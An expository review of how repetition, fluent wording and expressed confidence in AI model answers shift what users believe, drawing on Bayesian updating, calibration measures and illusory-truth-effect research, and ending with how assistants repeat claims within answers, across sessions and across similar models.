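# How repetition, fluency and expressed confidence in AI assistants shift what users believe

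## Style, content and warranted belief change

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about medicine, history and the news, and the answers change what they believe. Part of that change comes from the evidence in an answer, and part can come from its wording. Wänke and Hansen point out in *Relative Processing Fluency* (2015) that people judge a statement by how it feels to process as well as by its content. The features of wording that matter most here are how often the assistant repeats a claim, how easily the claim reads, and how sure the assistant sounds.

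### One claim in four wordings

An assistant could tell a user that lithium is the lightest metal in any of these ways:

- Plainly: "Of all metals, lithium has the lowest density."
- Repeated: "Of all metals, lithium has the lowest density. Lithium, then, has the lowest density of all metals."
- In smoother prose: "Lithium is the lightest metal."
- With certainty added: "Certainly, of all metals, lithium has the lowest density."

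The four versions make the same claim and support it only with the assistant's word. They share the same content, meaning the claims, reasons and evidence in a message. They differ in style, which is how a message presents that content, including its wording, length, layout, tone, repetition and stated certainty. Adding a table of densities would change the content, while adding bold type would change only the style.

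To vary style while holding content fixed, or the reverse, researchers need a way to measure both. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measure the detail of an answer by its citations, key facts and statistics. They measure its confidence by its use of hedges, such as "might" or "possibly", and definitive phrases, such as "clearly" or "without a doubt". An answer with neither counts as medium confidence.

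It is hard to change the style of an explanation without also changing its content. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had a model explain one answer at three levels of certainty and three lengths. The question concerned a moving cart that hits a stationary one and sticks to it, and the answer was that the two carts then have the same velocity. The long, unsure version adds that the carts may be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts stuck together. The short, sure version says that collisions conserve velocity, which is also wrong (they conserve momentum). The instruction to sound more or less sure therefore changed the reasons along with the tone. Only the shortest versions, which state the answer and how certain the model is without explaining why, differ in stated certainty alone.

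Length is also hard to separate from content. A longer answer usually contains more facts, so a reader who finds it more convincing may be responding appropriately to those facts. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher has to add words that carry no further reasons or evidence.

An assistant's hedging can be evidence about whether its answer is correct. Steyvers and colleagues describe a rule with two thresholds. The assistant uses unsure wording when its internal probability of being right is below the first, fairly sure wording between the two, and sure wording above the second. If that internal probability tracks accuracy, a reader who discounts the hedged answers is using evidence about them. If an assistant hedges out of politeness or at random, the same words are only style. A reader can't tell the two assistants apart from a single answer and needs a record of how often their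 hedged and unhedged answers were correct.

### Fluency and three kinds of confidence

Processing fluency is the felt ease of reading, understanding or recalling something. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* separates perceptual fluency, the ease of recognising a stimulus, from conceptual fluency, the ease of working out its meaning. A clear typeface helps perceptual fluency, and a familiar idea helps conceptual fluency. Repetition also raises fluency, and *Illusory implications* lists this increase among the explanations of the illusory truth effect, the tendency to judge a repeated statement truer than a comparable new one.

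"Confidence" has several meanings in this field. Expressed confidence is how sure a message sounds, in words or numbers. Model confidence is the probability a model assigns to its answer being correct, which researchers read from its internal outputs. For a multiple-choice question, Steyvers and colleagues take the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D and scale them to sum to one. For a short answer, they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability it gives to "true".

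Human confidence is the probability a reader assigns to the assistant's answer being correct. The reader normally sees only the text, so model confidence could affect human confidence mainly through expressed confidence. In a hypothetical example from Steyvers and colleagues, the model assigns a probability of 0.46 to its chosen option, the reader assigns it 0.95, and the option is wrong.

### How far a message should move a belief

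To call a belief change excessive, one needs a standard for the right amount. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which Juchli, Taroni and Aitken (2025), in *Measuring evidential phenomena for complex reasoning patterns about a mass of evidence*, use in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the reader's odds that the claim is true before reading the message, and the posterior odds are the odds after reading it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of receiving this message if the claim is true, divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false. Juchli and colleagues give the example of an eyewitness who would report a burglary with probability 0.99 if one took place and 0.02 if none did. The report multiplies the odds of a burglary by the likelihood ratio, which is 49.5.

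Suppose a user gives the lithium claim a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, perhaps because aluminium came to mind first, and that the assistant affirms 90% of true claims of this kind and 10% of false ones. The assistant's affirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the odds to 3 to 1, so the user should now give the claim a 75% chance. This change is fully warranted even though the user has seen no measurements, because a statement from a source with a good record is itself evidence.

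Then the assistant restates the claim in its closing summary. Juchli and colleagues show that the weight of a second report must be calculated given the first. Once the assistant has affirmed the claim, it is equally likely to repeat it in a summary whether the claim is true or false. The repetition therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the belief should stay at 75%. A reader who mistook the summary for a new report would multiply the odds by 9 again and reach 27 to 1, or about 96%. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel call this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias" in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (2003). The 96% would be correct if a second source, as reliable as the assistant and with independent errors, had affirmed the claim.

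Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) state the principle formally in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. They trace each report back to the distinct observations behind it and count each observation once, however many reports repeat it. Two conversations that rest on the same observations therefore warrant the same belief, even if one contains a single report and the other contains nine. The principle also covers less obvious repetition, such as when a user pastes an assistant's answer into a document and later asks the assistant to summarise the document. The claim then appears to be supported by the document, although no new observation has been added.

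A ratio of exactly 1 assumes that the assistant repeats its answer automatically. If the user asks it to check and it might retract, standing by the answer is some evidence that the answer is right. An assistant that stands by 95% of its right answers and 76% of its wrong ones gives a ratio of 1.25, which would raise the user's confidence only slightly, from 75% to about 79%. The increase shrinks toward zero as the two percentages get closer.

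The same arithmetic shows how much the word "certainly" should change a user's belief. If an assistant uses it with 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and hedges the rest, the word has a likelihood ratio of 2 and should raise the user's confidence from 75% to about 86%. A hedge has a ratio of 20 to 60, or one third, and should lower that confidence from 75% to 50%. If the assistant used "certainly" equally often in right and wrong answers, the word should have no effect. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, make the general point that the manner in which testimony is given counts as evidence where past outcomes have shown that it goes with accuracy.

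Reber and Unkelbach (2010) apply the same test to fluency in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a fluent statement is true depends on how often true statements are fluent, how often false ones are, and the base rate, which is the share of all statements that are true. If exposure makes true and false statements equally fluent, the first two quantities cancel and only the base rate is left. Reber and Unkelbach still defend reliance on fluency, arguing that most statements people meet are true, so believing the fluent ones yields more true beliefs than false ones. The defence works, but when true and false statements are equally fluent it depends entirely on the base rate, and a less fluent statement from the same pool would deserve just as much belief.

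They also give a reason why true statements might be more fluent in ordinary life. The Great Pyramid has one true height and many possible false ones, so people should meet the true figure more often than any single false one. An assistant that writes its errors as smoothly as its correct answers weakens this link between fluency and truth, at least for the fluency that comes from good prose.

All of this assumes that the user knows how reliable the assistant is, but few users do. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) still uses Bayes' rule in this case, but applies it to a weighted mixture of two accounts of the source. The account the user was given is weighted by the user's trust in it, and the user's own alternative gets the remaining weight. Suppose the user thinks the assistant is equally likely to be as good as described above or no better than a coin toss. The chance that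 it affirms the claim is then 70% if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. The user's belief in the claim should rise from 25% to about 44%, compared with 75% under full trust. Trust in the assistant should fall from 50% to 37.5%, because it has just asserted something the user thought unlikely. A cautious user and a trusting one can therefore respond differently to the same answer without either making a mistake.

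### Calibration and the Brier score

The case for Bayes' rule as the standard rests on accuracy. Hahn and colleagues note that, when the reliability of the evidence is known, updating by the rule minimises the expected inaccuracy of a person's beliefs, as measured by the Brier score. This score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false, so lower scores are better.

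A related idea is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements prove true. About 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated speaker puts at 80% are true. Steyvers and colleagues measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

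Consider an assistant that answers five questions and gets four right. The table compares four ways in which it could state its confidence.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on all five | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 60% on all five | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 80% on all five | 0 | 0.16 |
| 95% on the four right answers, 20% on the wrong one | 0.08 | 0.01 |

In the third row, each right answer scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the wrong one scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, which averages to 0.16. Overstating and understating confidence by the same amount worsen the score equally here. The last row has a worse calibration error than the third but a far better Brier score, because it assigns higher confidence to the right answers than to the wrong one. An assistant that always says 80% can be perfectly calibrated without helping the user decide which answer to check.

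Steyvers and colleagues therefore measure this second ability, discrimination, separately. They calculate the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both measures apply to readers as well as to models. The calibration gap is the difference between how well readers' confidence and the model's confidence match the model's accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well readers and the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

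The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a claim has probability q of being true and a speaker states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The speaker can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Developers have built training rewards on the score because of this property.

### Belief shift and belief switch

Measuring what an answer did to a user takes a rating before it and a rating after it. Wu and colleagues ask for a position between 0 (certainly false) and 100 (certainly true), bar the midpoint so that everyone takes a side, and subtract 50. Beliefs then run from −50 to 50, and the sign shows which side the person is on. With a set to +1 if the assistant supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it, the two measures are:

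belief shift = a × (after − before)

belief switch = 1 if before and after have opposite signs, otherwise 0

A positive shift is a move towards the assistant's position and a negative shift is a move away from it. If a user rates a claim at 80, reads an answer that calls it false, and then rates it at 60, the belief goes from 30 to 10 on the centred scale, so the shift is −1 × (10 − 30) = 20. Both centred ratings are positive, so there is no switch. Wu and colleagues call this pattern weakening. When the assistant agrees with the user and the user becomes surer, they call it reinforcement, which is also a shift without a switch. A user who goes from 55 to 45 after the same answer has switched with a shift of only 10, because a switch depends on where the user started as well as how far the user moved.

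Neither measure shows whether the change was warranted. To judge that, researchers have to compare the observed shift with the one Bayes' rule allows. In the lithium example, the assistant's first statement moved the user from 25% to 75%. This 50-point shift included a switch and was fully warranted. If the closing summary then moved the user to 96%, the further shift of about 21 points would be unwarranted. A study that counted only switches would miss it because the user stayed on the same side.

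## How repeating a claim makes it seem true

Psychologists have measured how repetition alone changes belief since 1977, when Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino published *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*. They asked people to judge the truth of plausible statements, some true, such as that lithium is the lightest metal, and some false, such as that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent). The participants returned two and four weeks later and judged lists that mixed old statements with new ones (Riesthuis and Woods, 2023, *That’s just like, your opinion, man*). Their ratings of the repeated statements rose with each session, and Hassan and Barber (2021) note in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* that the increase was as large for false statements as for true ones.

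### The standard experiment

Researchers still use this design with small changes. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) began with 128 trivia statements, half of them false. A separate group had rated the statements close to the middle of a seven-point truth scale, so few people would know which were true. In the exposure phase, each participant read 64 of the statements and sorted them by topic, a task that makes people read a statement without judging whether it is true. In the test phase, after a delay, participants rated a mixture of old and new statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true).

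Researchers measure the illusory truth effect as the average truth rating of repeated statements minus the average truth rating of new ones. Each statement is repeated for some participants and new for others, so the difference can't be due to the repeated statements being more plausible to begin with.

Half of the repeated statements are false, as are half of the new ones, so having seen a statement before is no reason to believe it more or less.

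If researchers don't tell participants that some statements are false, participants could take the exposure list as a set of facts and reasonably believe it. Mikell and Powell raise this objection in *Illusory implications* against two earlier experiments that gave no such warning. If the objection held generally, much of the effect of repetition would be ordinary trust in a source.

### The size of the effect

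Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) published the largest summary of this research, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They pooled 366 effects from 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, with g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Hedges' g is the difference between the two sets of ratings divided by their standard deviation, adjusted slightly for small samples. The estimate applies to a single earlier exposure, because Ye and colleagues excluded experiments that showed a statement several times before the test.

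The figure includes a correction for small-study effects. Small studies in this field report larger effects than big ones, as one would expect if small studies with null results tend to stay unpublished. The correction uses the relationship between each effect's size and its imprecision to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. It is less accurate when effects vary a lot between studies, as they do here, so the second decimal place deserves little weight. *The Truth About the Truth* (Dechêne, Stahl, Hansen and Wänke, 2010), an earlier meta-analysis of 51 studies, estimated the effect at 0.53 for the same comparison. The correction probably explains part of why the newer figure is lower.

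Converting g into rating points requires assuming a standard deviation. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, participants' average ratings of new statements had a standard deviation of 0.67 on a scale from 1 to 6. With that standard deviation, a g of 0.37 is a rise of 0.25 points, or 5% of the scale's length. With a standard deviation of 1, it would be a rise of 0.37 points, or about 7%. A single repetition therefore raises belief in a claim only slightly, but it does so for most people. In the experiment by Henderson and colleagues, 85% of participants rated repeated statements higher on average than new ones.

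The effect also varies widely between experiments. The variances that Ye and colleagues report imply that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.45 across experimental conditions, which is larger than the average effect. Some ways of presenting a repeated claim must therefore increase belief far more than others, and a few must have no effect or reduce belief.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

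Ye and colleagues grouped the effects by experimental design to look for the source of this variation. The table gives the average effect for the groups most relevant here.

| Design | g | 95% interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exposure: reading or listening only | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| First exposure: unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
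| First exposure: judging truth | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| Trivia and other plain statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| Same wording both times | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 350 |
| Reworded at test | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 | 16 |
| General warning before exposure | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 | 163 |
| No general warning before exposure | 0.44 | 0.32 to 0.57 | 41 |
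| Cue that the statement is true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 33 |
| No cue about the statement | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| Cue that the statement is false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |

The subgroup figures in the table are unadjusted, so part of any gap between them could come from other differences in design. Experiments with headlines, for example, may have used different tasks or delays from experiments with trivia. Ye and colleagues therefore also ran a regression that holds the other design features constant. Together, the features explained about 37% of the variation between studies.

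In both analyses, the effect of repetition depended heavily on what people did when they first saw a statement. Those who judged whether it was true showed almost no effect later, and the gap between them and passive readers was 0.46 in the regression. Judging truth may bring relevant knowledge to mind, which then competes with the influence of repetition. Participants may also remember their first answer and give it again. The protection seems temporary, since earlier work cited by Ye and colleagues found that it disappeared after about two days. Hassan and Barber add that it may depend on whether the reader knows enough for the check to help.

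General warnings made no reliable difference, whether they came before the exposure phase or before the test. This counts against the idea that participants are merely trusting the researchers, because people who know that the list contains falsehoods have no reason to trust it. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because Ye and colleagues could not establish for 162 of the 366 effects whether participants had received a warning before exposure. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman also reduced the effect with such a warning in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You Is True* (2020), so some warnings may work even though the average shows no reliable difference.

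Cues about a particular statement have a much larger effect. When a cue marked a statement as false at first exposure, people later rated it as slightly less true than statements they had never seen. Uncertainty phrases such as "it is unlikely that" had an average effect of −0.57, but this was based on only seven effects. Feedback after the exposure phase had an average effect of −1.12, also based on seven, while labels such as "disputed by fact-checkers" had no reliable influence (0.04, based on five).

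The figure for uncertainty phrases also needs care because "It is unlikely that" means a claim is probably false, whereas an ordinary hedge such as "might" leaves the question open. Hassan and Barber also cite an experiment in which the illusory truth effect persisted despite a qualifier that cast doubt on the statement. Even the overall reversal is modest. At a standard deviation of 0.67, a g of −0.18 is a drop of 0.12 points on a six-point scale, much less than a reliable sign of falsehood would justify.

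Rewording a claim does not weaken the effect. The average effect is larger for reworded statements than for exact repetitions, but only 16 effects involve rewording and the difference is not significant. People must therefore carry over the meaning of a claim from the first encounter, as well as its wording. The effect also did not differ significantly between true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33). Repetition in these experiments therefore does not meet the test that Reber and Unkelbach apply to fluency, because it increases belief in true and false statements about equally.

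### What further repetitions add

Hassan and Barber ran two experiments on how seeing a claim many times affects how true people think it is. Participants saw obscure but true trivia, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and rated how interesting each statement was every time it appeared. A week later, they rated how true old and new statements seemed, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Earlier exposures | Experiment 1: average rating (51 people) | Experiment 2: average rating (57 people) |
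|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | not tested |
| 5 | 4.49 | not tested |
| 7 | 4.49 | not tested |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | not tested | 4.72 |
| 27 | not tested | 4.87 |

The second encounter with a statement increases its perceived truth the most. One earlier exposure raised the truth rating by 0.51 points in Experiment 1 and 0.62 in Experiment 2. The next eight exposures together added 0.42 and 0.52, and going from 9 to 27 exposures added a statistically insignificant 0.09.

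Hassan and Barber call the curve logarithmic because ratings followed the logarithm of the number of exposures more closely than the number itself. But on a logarithmic curve each doubling adds the same amount, and these ratings flatten faster than that. A curve that levels off at around nine exposures would fit the average ratings at least as well.

The shape of the curve is more reliable than the size of the increases it shows. The samples were small, and only 51 of the 153 people who agreed to take part in Experiment 1 remained in the analysis. The first increase is also about twice the 0.25 points implied by the meta-analysis.

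The trivia in these experiments was not obviously meant to persuade anyone. Hassan and Barber contrast them with a study by Koch and Zerback, in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The interview included the claim that microcredits reduced poverty in emerging nations one, three, five or seven times. Repetition directly raised belief in the claim, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them, which lowered their trust in the speaker and their belief in the claim. When readers notice the repetition and the source has something to gain, this suspicion can therefore partly offset the increase in belief.

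### Implausible claims

Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, argue that repetition raises belief in every kind of statement, even when people have some idea whether it is true. They think ambiguous statements show the largest effect because of how people turn their impressions into answers.

Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, put this argument into mathematical form. Each statement has a plausibility p on a scale without upper or lower limits. A reader's impression of the statement varies around p with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the reader answers "true" if the impression exceeds 0.5. Repetition adds a fixed amount f to the plausibility, which gives

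P("true") = Φ((p + f − 0.5) / 0.5)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and f is 0 for a new statement. Suppose that repetition adds 0.4. For an ambiguous statement with p = 0.5, the share of "true" answers rises from 50% to 79%. For an implausible one with p = −0.5 it rises from 2% to 12%, and for an absurd one with p = −1 from 0.1% to 1.4%. The push is the same each time, but few impressions of an absurd statement lie close enough to the threshold for the push to change the answer.

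Aktepe and Heck fitted the model to data from two earlier studies and found that a constant effect of repetition could account for the results. They also point out that the effect can be constant on the underlying scale of plausibility and still be much smaller for absurd claims in people's actual answers. Those answers are the relevant measure of how many people would come to believe an absurd claim if it were repeated, and by that measure the number is low.

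The same reasoning helps to explain why some kinds of claim seem resistant to repetition. Béna and colleagues found that the effect of repetition was about four times as large for trivia as for conspiracy theories, but people also found the trivia more plausible. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) repeated the experiment with 296 people and matched the two kinds of statement for plausibility. For example, the claim that vaccines contain tiny mind-control devices had the same low plausibility rating as the claim that a hurricane is a cyclone over land.

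Repetition then raised ratings by 0.08 points for conspiracy theories and 0.15 for trivia, on a six-point scale. The planned test found no significant difference between these increases, although a secondary analysis found a very small one. Most of the earlier gap therefore seems to reflect differences in plausibility. The low figure for headlines in the meta-analysis may have a similar cause, since Ye and colleagues note that researchers often did not select headlines for ambiguity.

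### Claims that people know to be false

A claim can also contradict something the reader knows, even if it would sound reasonable to someone else. Fazio, Brashier, Payne and Marsh tested such claims in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015). In their second experiment, described in *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, 39 people judged 176 statements true or false. Half of the statements were about things most people know, such as which ocean is the largest, and half were about things most people don't, such as Billy the Kid's surname.

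Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, explain the two models that Fazio and her co-authors compared. In both, K is the chance that a person retrieves the right answer from memory, F is the chance that the person goes by the ease that comes with repetition and answers "true", and G is the chance of guessing "true" when neither happens. The models differ in which process takes priority. For a false statement, they give

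knowledge first: P("true") = (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

fluency first: P("true") = F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose K is 0.8, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0 to 0.2. The share of people who accept the false statement then rises from 10% to 12% in the knowledge-first model and to 28% in the fluency-first model. Acceptance of a comparable true statement rises from 90% to 92% in both. In the fluency-first model, the gap between the two acceptance rates shrinks from 80 to 64 percentage points, so repetition makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones. In the knowledge-first model, the gap stays at 80 points, and repetition only makes people more likely to answer "true" when they don't know.

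The 2015 data fitted the fluency-first model but not the knowledge-first model. Schmidt and Heck tested both again in three experiments that also varied the share of true statements. Their results support the idea that repetition makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones, but they could not reject the knowledge-first model once they allowed people to know different amounts about true and false statements. They also warn that F may capture familiarity or other effects of repetition as well as fluency. The claim in the 2015 paper's title is therefore less secure than its many citations suggest. In both models, a repeated falsehood can gain some acceptance even when most people know better. The models differ on whether the people who accept it had the right answer in memory and failed to use it.

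### How long the effect lasts

Comparisons across studies suggest that the effect hardly fades. Dechêne and her co-authors found effect sizes of 0.48 for tests on the same day, 0.43 for tests within a week and 0.48 for longer delays. In the newer meta-analysis, the averages are 0.46 for an immediate test, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after that, and the regression shows no steady decline. But studies with long delays may differ from those with short ones in many other ways, which could mask a decline.

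Henderson and colleagues avoided the problem by testing the same people at four delays, with statements from the same pool. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.68 points on a 7-point scale immediately after exposure, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. Ratings of new statements barely changed, so the gap shrank because ratings of repeated statements fell. The researchers registered their analysis in advance and had usable data from 567 people, which makes their result better evidence about delay than the cross-study averages. However, they tested only a single exposure to unfamiliar trivia. They also mention an earlier experiment that found no effect after ten minutes but a clear one after a week, which suggests that how the effect changes over time depends on the materials and the task.

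### Competing explanations

The most common explanation is that people take the fluency of a repeated statement as a sign of truth, because fluent statements have tended to be true in their experience. If people have learned this link, it should be possible to teach them the opposite one. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in *Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007), in which participants learned to associate fluency with falsehood and the effect of repetition then reversed. This is strong evidence that fluency affects belief through how people interpret it, not automatically.

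The fluency account also fits the finding that the effect appears reliably only when people see old and new statements together. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* treats this as a sign that relative fluency is decisive, since a statement feels easy only in comparison with a harder one. The meta-analysis gives weaker support, because only five effects come from experiments in which one group saw only old statements and another saw only new ones. Their average is 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which includes both no effect and a large one.

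A slightly different explanation is that people find a repeated statement familiar and infer that somebody must have asserted it. Familiarity and fluency both fade with time, so the decline that Henderson and colleagues observed is consistent with either explanation. The decline is evidence against a third explanation, that people forget where they saw the statement and attribute it to a better source, because forgetting should have made the effect grow. If clear print also makes new statements seem truer, familiarity can't be the whole explanation, but experiments on print have had mixed results.

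The referential theory of Unkelbach and Rom (2017) holds that a statement seems true when the ideas it connects are firmly linked in memory and fit together. To understand the claim that the California condor is the largest bird of prey, a reader draws on what they know about California, condors and large birds. Repetition strengthens the links between these ideas. Fluency still has a role in this theory, but as a result of the links, because firmly linked ideas are easier to process.

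The two accounts make different predictions about what happens when people read a statement and later see a new one that uses the same ideas to contradict it. The earlier reading should make the contradiction easier to process. If ease alone produced belief, the contradiction should then seem truer than an unrelated new statement. If the links between ideas matter, it should seem less true because it conflicts with them. *Illusory implications* reports that Unkelbach and Rom tested this with 89 people, who responded faster to the contradictions than to new statements but rated them as less true.

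Mikell and Powell used statements that conflict only by inference. Some participants read the falsehood that no American astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion of 1986. They later judged the true claim that the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in 2003. Reading a falsehood made people less likely to accept claims that conflicted with it and more likely to accept claims that followed from it. In each of the first two experiments, it changed the odds of a "true" answer by a factor of about 1.3 in the direction of the inference. In the third, where participants were told most clearly that the statements could be false, the effect was small and its interval only just excluded zero.

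Mikell and Powell argue that repetition also changes what people believe, because its effect spreads to other claims. A feeling of ease alone would affect only the repeated sentence and others like it. Their evidence favours this view, although the effects are small and both sets of statements appeared within a single session.

Positive feeling is the least established explanation. Easy processing is pleasant, and people may treat the pleasant feeling as a sign of truth. In *The face of illusory truth*, Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2025) recorded facial muscle activity in 75 students while they judged repeated and new statements. Repeated statements relaxed the muscle that draws the eyebrows together in a frown and the muscle that raises them, and these responses weakened after a week, as the truth effect did. But the frowning muscle responds to mental effort as well as to negative feeling,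 so its relaxation could mean that the statement was pleasant or only that it was easy to process.

Earlier experiments on the role of feeling had mixed results. Unkelbach and co-authors found that repetition made positive and negative statements seem truer to the same extent, which does not support a role for feeling. Stump and co-authors later found that briefly showing images of negative faces before the statements reduced the effect of repetition after a week but not after ten minutes. Feeling may contribute, but it does not explain why a contradiction would seem less true. The results on contradictions are the strongest evidence for distinguishing between the accounts, and they suggest that fluency works alongside a change in what people have stored in memory.

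### Repetition and certainty

Repetition also makes people more certain of their judgements. Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024), in *The illusory certainty*, analysed 29,490 judgements by 247 people, who first answered "true" or "false" and then rated their certainty from 1 to 6. Ten minutes after exposure, participants rated their certainty between 0.62 and 0.75 points higher for repeated statements than for new ones, depending on the data set. After a week, the difference had shrunk to between 0.15 and 0.30 points. These results did not differ systematically between true and false statements.

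The gain in confidence was largest when people judged the repeated statement true. After ten minutes, confidence also rose when they judged the statement false, by between 0.23 and 0.41 points. Repeating a claim can therefore make people who reject it more certain that it is false, while persuading others to accept it.

Stump, Voss and Rummel suggest that repeated corrections could harden the views of people who reject them, for instance about vaccines or the climate. This remains a conjecture, because they tested German students on neutral trivia, and the extra certainty about rejected statements was no longer detectable after a week. Desender, Boldt and Yeung found in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making* (2018) that people look for less further information when they feel surer of a judgement, so the added certainty could also have this effect while it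 lasts.

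## Ways assistants repeat claims, and what is known of the effect

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided how often people saw or heard a claim. People who use an AI assistant can encounter the same claim repeatedly in four ways. The assistant may state, restate and summarise the claim in one answer. It may return to the claim later in the conversation, or in a new conversation weeks later. Other users and other assistants may pass on the same claim, because models often give similar answers. The fourth way is that the assistant may repeat a claim that came from the user.

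### Within one answer

Many assistant answers state a conclusion, explain it and then restate it in a summary. This claim rests on common observation rather than measurement, and the closest evidence on the effects of such repetition comes from text written by people.

Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, showed 305 students a comment by a member of an invented Belgian party who wanted a more moderate policy on reproductive rights. Some students also saw two identical copies of the comment further down the page, which looked like a quirk of the email software. Students who saw the comment once estimated that 38% of party members agreed with it, and those who saw it three times estimated 44%. The difference remained among the 271 students who correctly recalled how many people had commented and whether the statements were identical,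 so noticing the repetition did not cancel its effect.

These students estimated how popular an opinion was but did not report whether they shared it. Weaver and colleagues cite a 1981 experiment by Harkins and Petty in which three arguments for compulsory exams from one student persuaded people no more than a single argument did. Repetition can also make readers suspicious, as it did in Koch and Zerback's newspaper interview. Users who ask an assistant whether a claim is true may also judge it as they first read it, and judging claims this way nearly removed the effect of repetition in the laboratory. A closing summary may therefore add little to users' belief in a claim.

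### Across turns and sessions

A language model generates each piece of text from everything in its input, including its own earlier output. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how software appends the model's output to the prompt and feeds the longer text back in. A claim from early in a conversation therefore influences later answers, and a memory feature can carry it into new conversations. This makes assistants likely to repeat claims, but it does not show how often they do.

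When an assistant repeats a claim in a later session, the repetition resembles the standard laboratory experiment more closely than a closing summary does, because time passes before the person sees the claim again. The laboratory results suggest a small rise in belief that shrinks over a month. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, cite work by Udry, White and Barber which found that exposures spread over time raise belief more than exposures all at once. Three mentions over three weeks could therefore raise belief more than three in one answer.

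### Similar answers from different models

A user who doubts an answer may ask another assistant, and the value of that second opinion depends on how alike the two models are. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. The researchers converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and scored the similarity of each pair, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the models. Answers from a single model averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases, so two users of the same assistant will often get much the same answer.

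These scores exaggerate how often models express the same idea. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, examined pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs have a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them score above 0.8. In the original data, 61% scored above 0.8 even under a setting meant to increase variety, so some convergence remains after accounting for the exaggeration. Neither team had a usable set of human answers to the same requests, so it is unclear whether models are more alike than people.

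Agreement on factual questions is harmless when the answer is right, so what matters is how often models make the same mistake. On multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, two models that both err would pick the same wrong option a third of the time if they chose at random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more agreement than chance, including 97% for one pair of closely related models. More accurate models shared more of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

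Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The typical range for people is 0.1 to 0.3, but that figure comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. An event that nobody could foresee also makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so even independent forecasters' errors are somewhat correlated.

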